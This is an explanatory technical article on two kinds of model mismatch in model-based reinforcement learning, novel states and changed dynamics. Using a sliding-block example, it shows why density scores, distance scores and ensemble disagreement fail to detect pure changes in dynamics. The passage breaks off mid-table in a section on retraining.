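# Novel states and changed dynamics: two kinds of model mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning, and which signals detect each

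## What is the difference between a novel state and changed dynamics?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot learns from experience to predict the effects of its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose actions that earn more reward. The predictions can fail because the agent reaches a novel state, meaning a situation its training data don't cover. They can also fail because the dynamics have changed, so that the same action in a familiar situation now has a different effect. A robot trained at walking pace reaches novel states when it starts to run. If it walks at its usual pace on a freshly mopped floor, it faces changed dynamics.

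Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. A *state*, $s$, describes the current situation fully enough that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. The agent takes an *action*, $a$, and the environment moves to a next state, $s'$. The *transition law*, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the *dynamics*, specifies how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

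A *transition model* is a learned approximation to the transition law. It is trained to predict the next state from a state and an action, using transitions logged while a controller ran the system. The log covers only the state-action pairs that the controller visited, and it reflects the law at the time of logging. A pair is *familiar* if the log covers the region around it and *novel* if it does not. Novelty is separate from a change in the law after logging, which can happen at familiar and novel pairs alike.

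### The sliding block

Take a 2 kg block that a force pushes across a floor. The state is the block's speed $v$, the action is the force $F$, and one step lasts 0.05 seconds. While the block slides forward, its speed changes in each step by

$$\Delta v = 0.05\left(\frac{F}{m} - \mu g\right),$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.30 on the dry floor) and $g = 9.8$ m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s comes on top. The transition model predicts $\Delta v$ from $v$ and $F$, and adding that to the current speed gives the next state.

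The training log holds 500 pushes on the dry floor. Speed and force are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0.5 m/s and 6 N and standard deviations of 0.2 m/s and 1 N. In a typical push, the 6 N force accelerates the block by 3.00 m/s² and friction slows it by 2.94 m/s², so it gains 0.003 m/s in one step, far less than the noise. At 5 N the block loses 0.022 m/s per step, and at 7 N it gains 0.028 m/s.

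In case A the block moves at 2 m/s on the same dry floor. That speed is 7.5 standard deviations above the training mean, and the fastest of the 500 logged speeds was probably near 1.1 m/s. But the formula for $\Delta v$ does not contain $v$, so a 6 N push still adds 0.003 m/s.

In case B, the block moves at 0.5 m/s under a 6 N push, which is a typical state-action pair in the log, but the floor is wet and its friction coefficient has dropped to 0.20. Friction now slows the block by only 1.96 m/s², so the block gains 0.052 m/s per step. That is 0.049 m/s more than before, an increase of about two and a half times the standard deviation of the noise.

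Cargo or a worn motor can also change the law, as water does. With 1 kg of cargo, the block loses 0.047 m/s per step under a 6 N push on the dry floor. With a worn motor that delivers 5 N when the controller commands 6 N, it loses 0.022 m/s per step. The worn motor counts as changed dynamics because the action here is the commanded force. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses the same convention. Its detector receives the action that the controller commanded, and under an actuator fault the environment may execute a different one.

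### Two shifts, and the rule that separates them

Write $p_{\text{train}}$ for the probabilities behind the training log and $p_{\text{dep}}$ for those in deployment, when the agent is at work.

Case A is *covariate shift*, named after the statistical term for an input variable. The agent visits state-action pairs with different frequencies than in training, so $p_{\text{dep}}(s,a) \neq p_{\text{train}}(s,a)$, but the transition law is the same, so $p_{\text{dep}}(s' \mid s,a) = p_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s,a)$. Case B is *conditional shift*, in which the transition law differs, so $p_{\text{dep}}(s' \mid s,a) \neq p_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s,a)$ for some pairs that the agent visits.

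The two can occur together, so it helps to have a way of saying how much of each is present. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, draw outcomes from $P$ and average the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under $P$ and their probability under $Q$. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For whole transitions the divergence obeys a chain rule:

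$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{dep}}(s,a,s') \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(s,a,s')\big) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{dep}}(s,a) \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_{\text{dep}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{dep}}(s'\mid s,a) \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The probability of a transition is the probability of the state-action pair times the probability of the next state given that pair, $p(s,a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$. The logarithm of a ratio of two such products is the sum of two log ratios, one for pairs and one for next states. Averaging each over deployment transitions gives the two terms on the right. The split is exact, with no interaction term.

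In the block example, speeds and forces on the first wet step of case B follow their training distributions, so the first term is zero. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the second term is $0.049^2/(2 \times 0.02^2)$, or 3.0 nats. For case A, suppose that the deployed speeds are normally distributed around 2 m/s with the training standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and that the forces follow their training distribution. The first term is then $1.5^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)$, or 28.1 nats, and the second is zero.

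Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, derive the same split in terms of mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another). They define the total shift as how much a transition reveals about whether it came from training or from test. They also prove that, for any model that predicts outputs from inputs, the error on the training distribution plus the error on the test distribution is at least as large as the conditional part of the shift. Covariate shift sets no such minimum, since one model can be right about both slow and fast blocks. But no function of speed and force alone can be right about both the dry floor and the wet one, and more dry-floor data would not help.

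The order of the two distributions matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. *NICO++* (2022), a benchmark paper on domain generalisation, puts the training distribution first, so its conditional term averages over training inputs. Putting the deployment distribution first makes more sense for a running agent, because a change in dynamics then counts in proportion to how often the agent now encounters it. But if the agent encounters a state-action pair that had zero probability in training, the first term becomes infinite and the second has no training dynamics to compare against.

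### Four combinations, and why novelty is not error

Familiar or novel, unchanged or changed: crossing the two gives four situations, here for a block under a 6 N push.

| State-action pair | Transition law | The block | True change of speed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Unchanged | 0.5 m/s, dry floor | +0.003 m/s |
| Novel | Unchanged | 2 m/s, dry floor (case A) | +0.003 m/s |
| Familiar | Changed | 0.5 m/s, wet floor (case B) | +0.052 m/s |
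| Novel | Changed | 2 m/s, wet floor | +0.052 m/s |

The last row is harder to classify because the training data include no samples from the dry floor at 2 m/s, although a law governed the block's motion there too. If a fast block on a wet floor gains speed unexpectedly, one cannot tell from the training data alone whether the floor changed or the model extrapolated badly. Federici and colleagues make the general point that the training distribution's conditional law is undefined where that distribution has zero probability, and that nothing guarantees the model's predictions there without outside assumptions. For the block, that assumption could be Newton's second law.

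Familiarity depends on the state and action together, and it comes in degrees. Speed and force vary independently in the block's log, so a slow block under a strong push is familiar. If the logging controller had always pushed harder at higher speeds, a speed of 0.3 m/s with a force of 7.5 N would be a novel pair, even though the log would contain many examples of that speed and many of that force.

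A model can still be accurate at a novel state, as case A shows for at least one sort of model. If we fit a straight-line model in speed and force to the 500 samples and use it to predict at 2 m/s, the uncertainty in the fitted slope produces a typical error of about 0.007 m/s, a third of the noise in a single step. In case B the same model is off by 0.049 m/s, seven times as much. Yet the chain rule gave 28 nats for case A and only 3 for case B, because the first term measures how easily an observer could tell the deployment inputs from the training inputs and contains no information about the model's accuracy.

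A different model might do badly in case A. A flexible neural network has no data between roughly 1.1 and 2 m/s to constrain it, so its prediction there depends on its architecture and random starting weights. The straight line would also fail if friction grew with speed in a way that the slow pushes never revealed, even though the law had not changed. So novelty removes the grounds for trusting a model, but the model may still be right. Mittag and colleagues built one of their scores for cases where an agent has entered unfamiliar states but every transition is still predictable, a situation that monitoring prediction errors cannot detect.

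The converse error, assuming that the model is accurate wherever the inputs are familiar, is more serious. In case B, the inputs are familiar but the model is wrong, and no score computed from the speed and the force alone can distinguish case B from normal running.

### The words in use

Different research communities have named these things separately, and the names overlap badly.

*Concept shift* is the general machine-learning term for conditional shift. It comes from classification, where a model assigns labels to inputs. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates it with soft drinks, whose American names vary by region although the drinks do not. In the chapter's extreme example, every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the photographs stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the photographs alone. Similarly,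 nobody could detect a wet floor from only a log of the block's speeds and forces in its first moments there. But the block's next speed, which corresponds to the label, arrives 0.05 seconds later, whereas true labels for the photographs may never arrive.

The same chapter treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the inputs cause the output. States and actions cause next states, so there is some reason to assume covariate shift for a transition model. But the assumption fails when a cause missing from the state, such as the wetness of the floor, takes a new value.

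People who build monitors call conditional shift *out-of-distribution dynamics*. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, define the task as detecting when the dynamics of a process over time differ from the training dynamics. *Off-dynamics* reinforcement learning concerns the same shift, but aims to carry a policy (the rule an agent uses to pick its actions) from one set of dynamics to another. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, do this by lowering the reward for transitions that would show that the agent is still in the source environment. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, define the setting as two decision processes that share states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. Their benchmark multiplies the friction of simulated robots by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. The sliding block's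 wet floor, at two thirds of the old friction, would be a mild case by that standard.

The term *domain shift* covers both kinds of mismatch, since it means any difference between the training environment and the one in use. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose breaking it down by the elements of the decision process: states, actions, rewards, transition function and starting distribution. They consider seven hazards for a warehouse vehicle, including noisy sensors, a changed layout and a vehicle malfunction, and trace each to one or two of these elements.

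*Model drift* is an even looser term. Practitioners use it when a deployed model's accuracy decays over time, a symptom that either shift can produce. The textbook's examples of slowly changing distributions include both kinds of shift. Spammers who write messages unlike any earlier ones present the filter with novel inputs. When a shop's recommender still offers Santa hats in January, the customers and the hats are the same as before, but the customers respond differently.

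The broadest term is *out-of-distribution*, which the literature applies to states, transitions, observations, rewards and whole trajectories, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) say that earlier work never agreed on a definition, and they propose two types. *State-based* execution happens at states that training covered too thinly, and *environment-based* execution happens under a transition function that differs from the one in training. These types are close to novel states and changed dynamics, and the paper's tests fit the same distinction. The state-based tests use high-speed states of a simulated pendulum with unaltered physics, while the environment-based tests change the pendulum's gravity, mass or length.

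The match is imperfect, because their state-based type also includes states where the outcome is random no matter how much data one collects, such as a slippery spot the agent has visited ten thousand times. Their formal criterion compares the next state with what one would expect from the training experience, and it is designed to respond to both types. That is a sensible choice for an alarm, but it doesn't show which type triggered it.

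### Sorting shifts by their cause

The chain rule compares distributions of data but doesn't identify what made them differ. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from June 2026, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues instead classify shifts by origin. They divide one step of interaction into five components, each with its own generating function: the distribution of starting states, the mechanism that turns a state into an observation, the implementation of the policy (for example, the numerical precision at which it runs), the transition dynamics and the reward. A shift exists only if at least one generating function differs. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new states without any shift, but changing the rule shifts the transition dynamics.

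A second axis is when the change happens, which can be between training and deployment, during operation, or both. For example, training with a block in a dry laboratory and then deploying in a wet factory involves a change between training and deployment, while a spill in the middle of a run is a change during operation.

This scheme treats a change in which states the agent visits as an effect, never a cause, so "covariate shift" as defined above is not one of the five sources. How Wibowo and colleagues would classify the block moving at 2 m/s therefore depends on how it reached that speed. If somebody released it at 2 m/s at the start of the run, they would record a shift in the starting distribution. If the controller had learned to push harder, they would record no shift, because learning changes the policy's parameters but none of the generating functions. If a wet floor let the block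 reach that speed, which takes about 29 steps of 6 N pushes, the source would be the transition dynamics and the high speed a consequence. The first term of the chain rule is large in all three cases.

Neither scheme is wrong, but the causal one is better for deciding what to repair, while the distributional one is better for deciding whether to trust the model at this moment. That second decision doesn't depend on how the block came to be moving so fast. Much of the work on learning from a fixed dataset uses "distributional shift" to mean the gap between the pairs in the dataset and the pairs that the new policy visits. Wibowo and colleagues exclude that gap from their sources and leave it to future work.

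Both schemes depend on what the state includes, and published classifications disagree about this. Lyu and colleagues count a new maze layout as a dynamics shift, because their simulated four-legged robot starts where it always did but now hits a wall where there was none. Wibowo and colleagues treat the layout as part of each episode's starting state, so they count a changed layout as a shift in the distribution of starting states. Both classifications are coherent. If the block had a sensor that measured friction, and its reading were added to the state, case B would become a novel state under unchanged dynamics. Whether an event counts as novelty or as changed dynamics therefore depends partly on how the designer defined the state.

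Wibowo and colleagues know what caused the mismatch in their experiments because they changed the component themselves. They call inferring an unknown cause from data an open problem, and they show how the data can fail to reveal it. Suppose 70% of runs begin with the agent on the left side of a room, and its camera works properly. Later, only 30% of runs begin there, and the camera's image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" at the start of 70% of runs in both periods, so the observations look identical until the agent moves and the mirrored image shifts the wrong way.

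## Why can density and distance scores not see changed dynamics?

A novelty score measures how much the block's speed and the force on it differ from those in the training log. Neither the speed nor the force changes at the moment the floor gets wet, so the score doesn't change then either.

### How the scores work

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, in units of the data's own spread. The input $x$ is either the state or the state and action together. Write $\bar{x}$ for the training mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. The distance is

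$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}.$$

When the variables are independent, as in the block's log, this amounts to counting how many standard deviations each variable is from its training mean and combining the counts by Pythagoras' theorem. Case A scores 7.5, all from its speed. Case B scores 0 because its speed and force are both at their training means. The same speed and force also scored 0 before the floor got wet, because the formula does not include friction.

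The covariance matters when variables are correlated. A speed of 0.3 m/s with a 7.5 N push has a distance of 1.8 in the block's log, but the distance would be 5.6 if speed and force had a correlation of 0.9. A score computed from speed alone would be 1 in both cases.

A mean and a covariance describe a single cloud of points, but a log can have gaps. If it held only pushes near 0.2 m/s and pushes near 0.8 m/s, a speed of 0.5 m/s could be at the mean and get a distance of zero even though there was no data near it. The *nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this problem. It keeps all 500 logged pairs, rescales each variable by its standard deviation, and measures the distance from the new input to the closest pair (or to the fifth or tenth closest, so that one stray point matters less). In case A the distance is about 4.5, the rescaled gap between 2 m/s and the fastest logged speed. In case B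 it is about 0.06, because the log is densest there.

*Kernel density estimation* places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up. For $n$ points $x_i$ with $d$ variables, a bump shape $K$ and a bump width $h$,

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right),$$

and the novelty score is $-\log \hat{p}(x)$. With bell-shaped bumps 0.3 standard deviations wide, case B scores about 1.9 and case A scores on the order of 100.

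An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the input into fewer numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on the log makes the rebuilding error small for familiar inputs. The error serves as the novelty score, assuming the networks will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

Each score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so 5% of normal steps cause a false alarm. For the block's Mahalanobis distance, that threshold is 2.45. Case A is far above it, and case B has the lowest possible score.

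### Why the alarm rate stays the same

The zero in case B is not a peculiarity of the Mahalanobis distance or of a push at the exact centre of the data. Let $T(s,a)$ be any novelty score. Once training ends, $T$ is a fixed function, so the same pair always gets the same score. Let $R$ be the set of pairs whose score exceeds the threshold $c$. Then

$$P_{\text{dep}}\big(T(s,a) > c\big) = P_{\text{dep}}\big((s,a) \in R\big) = P_{\text{train}}\big((s,a) \in R\big) = P_{\text{train}}\big(T(s,a) > c\big).$$

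The outer equalities restate the definition of $R$. The middle one holds because a pure conditional shift does not change the distribution of state-action pairs. The probability of an alarm after the change (left-hand side) therefore equals the false-alarm rate (right-hand side) at every threshold, so the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores above a randomly chosen normal one) is 0.5. A better density model or a larger training log would not help, because the argument does not depend on the form of $T$.

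A score that cannot detect the change still raises alarms at its false-alarm rate, which can mislead a careless tester. The block takes 20 steps per second, so a 5% rate produces about one alarm per second. A tester who wets the floor and waits will soon get an alarm, and may record it as a fast detection even though the alarm would have happened on a dry floor too.

Pooling many scores doesn't help if the whole sequence of inputs keeps the same distribution. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between the input sequences before and after the change, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An alarm computed from the inputs is such an event, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $\delta$. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a bound of this kind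 for pooled scores from stock-ranking models. The bound requires the joint distribution of the inputs to stay fixed. If each input looks normal by itself but the combinations are unusual, $\delta$ is above zero and detection is possible.

Sanderink also tested the bound on photographs. Pooled over 10,000 images, the scores reached an AUROC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, and exactly 0.500 when the images stayed the same and only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports the same pattern for 1.37 million loans, using four monitors that tracked a credit model's inputs, scores and confidence. When only the relation between applicants' features and repayment changed, none of the monitors moved in any time window. When the features changed, the input monitor moved by up to 1.84, on an index where 0.2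 is a common alarm threshold. Both null results follow from the design of the tests, so they are checks on the mathematics and don't show how often pure conditional shifts occur in practice.

### Which premise fails first

The argument has two premises: the score does not take the next state as input, and the visited pairs still follow their training distribution. A designer can make the first false by scoring whole transitions or windows of recent history. The second fails on its own, often within a few steps, because each next state produced by the changed dynamics becomes the current state one step later.

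Suppose the controller keeps commanding 6 N after the floor gets wet. After 10 steps (half a second), the block moves at 1.02 m/s and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.6, which is above the threshold. But the score is high because of the block's speed, and it would be the same at that speed on a dry floor. The delay before the score crosses the threshold also depends on the controller. A controller that reduces the force when the block speeds up may keep it at familiar speeds for much longer.

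This is why Mittag and colleagues apply dynamics faults in OOD-RL-Bench while the simulation runs. Editing a stored run afterwards would leave out the later states that the fault causes. Their observation-delay test replaces each recorded state with one from up to 10 steps earlier. The agent normally visits all of these delayed states, so a density score computed from single states cannot detect the delay.

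### Where the scores are useful, and where they fail at their own task

Novelty scores do detect case A, and they do so before the agent acts, because a planner can score a state it is only considering without observing an outcome. They also catch thinly covered states, which existing transition-based detectors miss, as Prashant and colleagues point out. But many of the states they flag may be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation.

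Density and distance scores also become worse at detecting novel inputs as the number of dimensions grows. If 500 training points are drawn from independent standard normal variables, the expected number within one standard deviation of the centre is about 197 with two variables and 0.09 with ten. With ten variables, even an input at the centre, where the density is highest, has almost no close neighbours, so nearest-neighbour distances and density estimates separate familiar from novel inputs less sharply.

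With the Mahalanobis distance, ordinary variation in many coordinates can also hide a large deviation in one. The simulated humanoid robot in Mittag and colleagues' tests has 45 state coordinates. If these were independent and normally distributed, a threshold at the 95th percentile would raise an alarm on only about 40% of steps where one coordinate was four standard deviations from its mean. If the state had only two coordinates, the same deviation would always raise an alarm.

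Autoencoders can fail even with very few variables. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can rebuild points perfectly at any distance from the training data. Such a network keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest, so an input can move any distance along a kept direction without increasing the reconstruction error. This could easily happen with the sliding block if its speed were recorded in centimetres per second and the data left unscaled. The standard deviation would then be 20 for speed and 1 for force. An autoencoder that compressed each pair of speed and force to one number would keep the speed and replace every force with roughly the mean. It would then rebuild case A almost exactly and give it a lower novelty score than an everyday push of 7 N at 0.5 m/s.

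Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. ReLU units output zero below a cut-off and rise linearly above it. Few of them switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so a network built from them acts linearly there. Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for an image that it should have rebuilt badly but rebuilt well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt normal digit had an error of 8.47. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some of those it vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. Since they searched for the failure, we can't tell from their result how often a robot would run into one. But a designer who has only normal data can't easily tell whether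 a given autoencoder has the fault.

### Keeping a planner inside its training data

Planning makes novel states more likely, because a planner searches for action sequences with good predicted outcomes, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for *world models*, here meaning transition models that predict in a compressed (*latent*) representation of camera images. An optimised plan can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the training data.

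*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) adds a novelty score to the planner's cost. Its world model uses a pretrained network, DINOv2, to turn an image into a latent state, and a second network to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Jing and Boularias train a variational autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the latent states of the world model's training images. The novelty score is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each predicted state.

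The planner samples many action sequences from a normal distribution and rolls each one forward through the world model. Each sequence gets the cost

$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the difference between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r(z_i)$ is the rebuilding error for the predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is a weight. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, fits a new normal distribution to them, and repeats.

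Jing and Boularias tested this in simulation, where a robot arm rearranged loose particles, a rope or a cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small, with 100 random runs each for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. They measured results by Chamfer distance (lower is better), which compares the final arrangement with the goal by matching each particle to its nearest counterpart.

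| Task | No novelty penalty | With penalty, best weight | Range over the four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 0.362–0.422 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.014–1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 5.372–8.246 |

For the rope and the cloth, every penalty weight Jing and Boularias tried beat planning without the penalty. For the particles, the gain was 7% at the best weight, and one of the other weights did worse than no penalty. The headline results are for the best of four weights on each task, each averaged over five scenes, and the researchers describe no separate scenes for choosing the weight. So the improvement is credible for rope and cloth, but its size is probably overstated.

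A density or distance score computed only on the predicted state can miss an unfamiliar action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, argue that a world model given such an action often predicts a familiar-looking outcome. Suppose the planner considers a 30 N push on the block while it moves at 0.5 m/s. The true next speed is 1.10 m/s, but a network whose output flattens outside its training data might predict 0.53 m/s. That speed looks normal, although the force is 24 standard deviations from its training mean.

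Seo and colleagues compared two density scores on a simulated car that had to avoid a region missing from its training data. Their safety monitor recognised 56% of the unsafe states when the score covered only the predicted latent state, and 87% when it covered the latent state and the action together.

The latent representation can also make distance scores unreliable. *ATLAS* (2026) points out that two latent spaces can have equally well-behaved overall distributions and still preserve very different relations between states, so a small latent distance doesn't guarantee that two physical situations are alike.

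An alternative to penalising novel plans is to make them familiar to the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly fine-tunes the world model on corrected versions of the trajectories its planner proposes, which widens the region where the model is accurate. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their penalty, by contrast, biases the planner against unseen states, including ones where the model would have predicted correctly.

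None of this protects a planner against changed dynamics unless the new training data come from after the change. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances appear during operation, and they warn that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition. Suppose a planner has to hold the block at 0.5 m/s. The dry-floor model recommends a push of 5.88 N, and every step of the imagined run is familiar, so the novelty penalty is close to zero. On the wet floor, that push speeds the block up by 0.049 m/s per step. Replanning from the measured speed corrects some of the error, but each new plan uses the same wrong friction. Holding the speed on the wet floor takes a push of 3.92 N, which is about two standard deviations below the training mean, so a penalty on unfamiliar state-action pairs would penalize the correct action.

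## Does ensemble disagreement respond to changed dynamics?

Ensemble disagreement doesn't respond to changed dynamics unless someone retrains the ensemble on data from after the change, and even then the response can be tiny. Disagreement compares the models' predictions of the block's motion only with each other, not with what the block actually did. So although it looks more promising than a density score because it uses the predictions that the wet floor makes wrong, it doesn't measure their error.

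### How an ensemble works

An *ensemble* is a set of transition models, typically four to seven, that learn from the same log. In *MOPO*, a method for learning from a fixed log without further interaction (*offline* reinforcement learning), Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) train each member independently as a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over the next state. For the block, member $i$ would output a predicted change of speed $\mu_i(v,F)$ and a noise level $\sigma_i(v,F)$. Training by maximum likelihood then amounts to minimising

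$$\sum_{\text{log}} \left[\frac{(\Delta v - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i^2\right].$$

The first term grows when a prediction misses by more than the stated noise, and the second keeps the noise level from growing without limit.

The ensemble members differ because each starts from its own random weights and usually receives the data in its own order. Some designers also train each member on its own *bootstrap sample*, which here is 500 pushes drawn from the block's log with replacement, so some pushes appear more than once and others not at all. Where the log is dense, training brings the members' predictions close together. The log has no data at 2 m/s, so their predictions there can differ.

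The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines disagreement as the members' average squared distance from their mean prediction:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\| f_m(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \big\|^2, \qquad \bar f(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(s,a).$$

*MOReL* (2020), another offline method, instead measures disagreement as the largest gap between any two members' predictions, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. Every variant is computed from only a state and an action, so the argument about the alarm rates of novelty scores also applies to disagreement, which has an AUROC of 0.5 under a pure conditional shift.

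A short identity shows what disagreement can reveal about error. Let $y$ be the true average change of speed for some push. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m - \bar f)^2 .$$

The left side is the members' average squared error and the last term is their disagreement, so the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. If the members are far apart, some of them must be wrong. But the error can be arbitrarily large even when disagreement is small, because the members can agree closely on a wrong answer. In case B, disagreement makes up about 0.03% of the squared error.

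Researchers often call disagreement *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty from limited data, as opposed to *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which agreement among members indicates a reliable model of the environment if the model has enough capacity to represent it. That interpretation needs a second condition, that the environment's dynamics have not changed since the data were collected. Some methods use "epistemic" for a different quantity. The signal with that name in *TRIAGE* (2026), for example, is a residual that compares the ensemble's mean prediction with the observed transition.

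### The variance formula for the block

Disagreement among neural networks has no simple formula, but for a straight-line model the calculation takes a few lines. Keep $\bar x$ and $\Sigma$ from the Mahalanobis distance, let $x$ be the pair of speed and force, and fit to the $n$ logged pushes

$$\Delta v = b_0 + b^\top (x - \bar x) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted $b_0$ is the average of the $n$ measured changes of speed, so its variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The fitted slopes $b$ have covariance $(\sigma^2/n)\,\Sigma^{-1}$. Subtracting $\bar x$ makes the errors in $b_0$ and $b$ uncorrelated, so their contributions to the prediction simply add:

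$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}(x-\bar x)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + M(x)^2\big).$$

For this model, then, the uncertainty due to limited data is the Mahalanobis distance $M(x)$ on another scale, and the two rank all inputs identically. An ensemble of straight-line models fitted to bootstrap samples has approximately this variance. (Straight-line models that differ only in their starting weights would all end up with the same fit, since least squares has a single solution here. Their disagreement would be zero everywhere, even in case A.)

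With 500 pushes and a noise level of 0.02 m/s, the standard deviation at the centre of the data is $0.02/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.0009 m/s. In case A the distance is 7.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.0068 m/s, close to the typical error at that speed. In case B the distance is zero, so the standard deviation is still 0.0009 m/s, but the error is 0.049 m/s, about 55 times as large.

The rescaling is useful because it puts the disagreement in the units of the prediction, so one can compare it with the error a controller can tolerate. The disagreement also shrinks as the log grows. With 50,000 pushes instead of 500, the Mahalanobis distance of case A would still be about 7.5, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.0007 m/s, because a line fitted to that much data extrapolates accurately. However, if friction grew with speed, all the members would extrapolate along similar wrong lines and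 agree.

### Gaussian processes

Many safe-learning methods use a *Gaussian process* (GP) instead of an ensemble. A GP is a probability distribution over functions, and conditioning it on data gives both a prediction and a variance at every input. A *kernel* $k(z,z')$ specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ vary together, usually less the farther apart they are. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of logged inputs, let $k_z$ hold those between a new input $z$ and each logged input, and let $y$ be the vector of measured outputs. If the function is zero on average before any data arrive, the prediction and its variance are

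$$\mu(z) = k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_z .$$

The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount the data remove. The measured outputs $y$ appear in the prediction but not in the variance, so if every push in the log had changed the block's speed by twice as much, $s^2(z)$ would not change at any $z$. With a linear kernel and a very wide prior, the variance reduces to the straight-line formula above.

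The variance is exactly independent of $y$ only if the *hyperparameters* are fixed. These are the noise level $\sigma$ and the kernel's settings, such as how quickly the correlation fades with distance. In practice, people often tune the hyperparameters to the measured outputs, which lets $y$ affect the variance indirectly, but only when someone refits the model. Until then, the GP's variance is the same on the wet floor as on the dry one.

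### What happens after retraining

Retraining on recent data looks like the obvious remedy, and it can make matters worse if the old data stay in the log. Suppose the block makes 100 pushes on the wet floor, spread over the same speeds and forces as the old log, and the 100 new samples join the 500 old ones. No new variable records which floor a sample came from, so least squares averages the two. At 0.5 m/s and 6 N, the retrained model predicts

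$$\tfrac{500}{600}\times 0.003 + \tfrac{100}{600}\times 0.052 = 0.011 \text{ m/s},$$

which is wrong on both floors. The error on the wet floor is still about 0.041 m/s. But the formula now has $n = 600$, so the standard deviation falls to 0.0008 m/s.

| Situation at 6 N | Standard deviation of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s, dry floor | 0.0009 m/s | about 0.0009 m/s |
| 2 m/s, dry floor (case A) | 0.0068 m/s | about 0.007 m/s |
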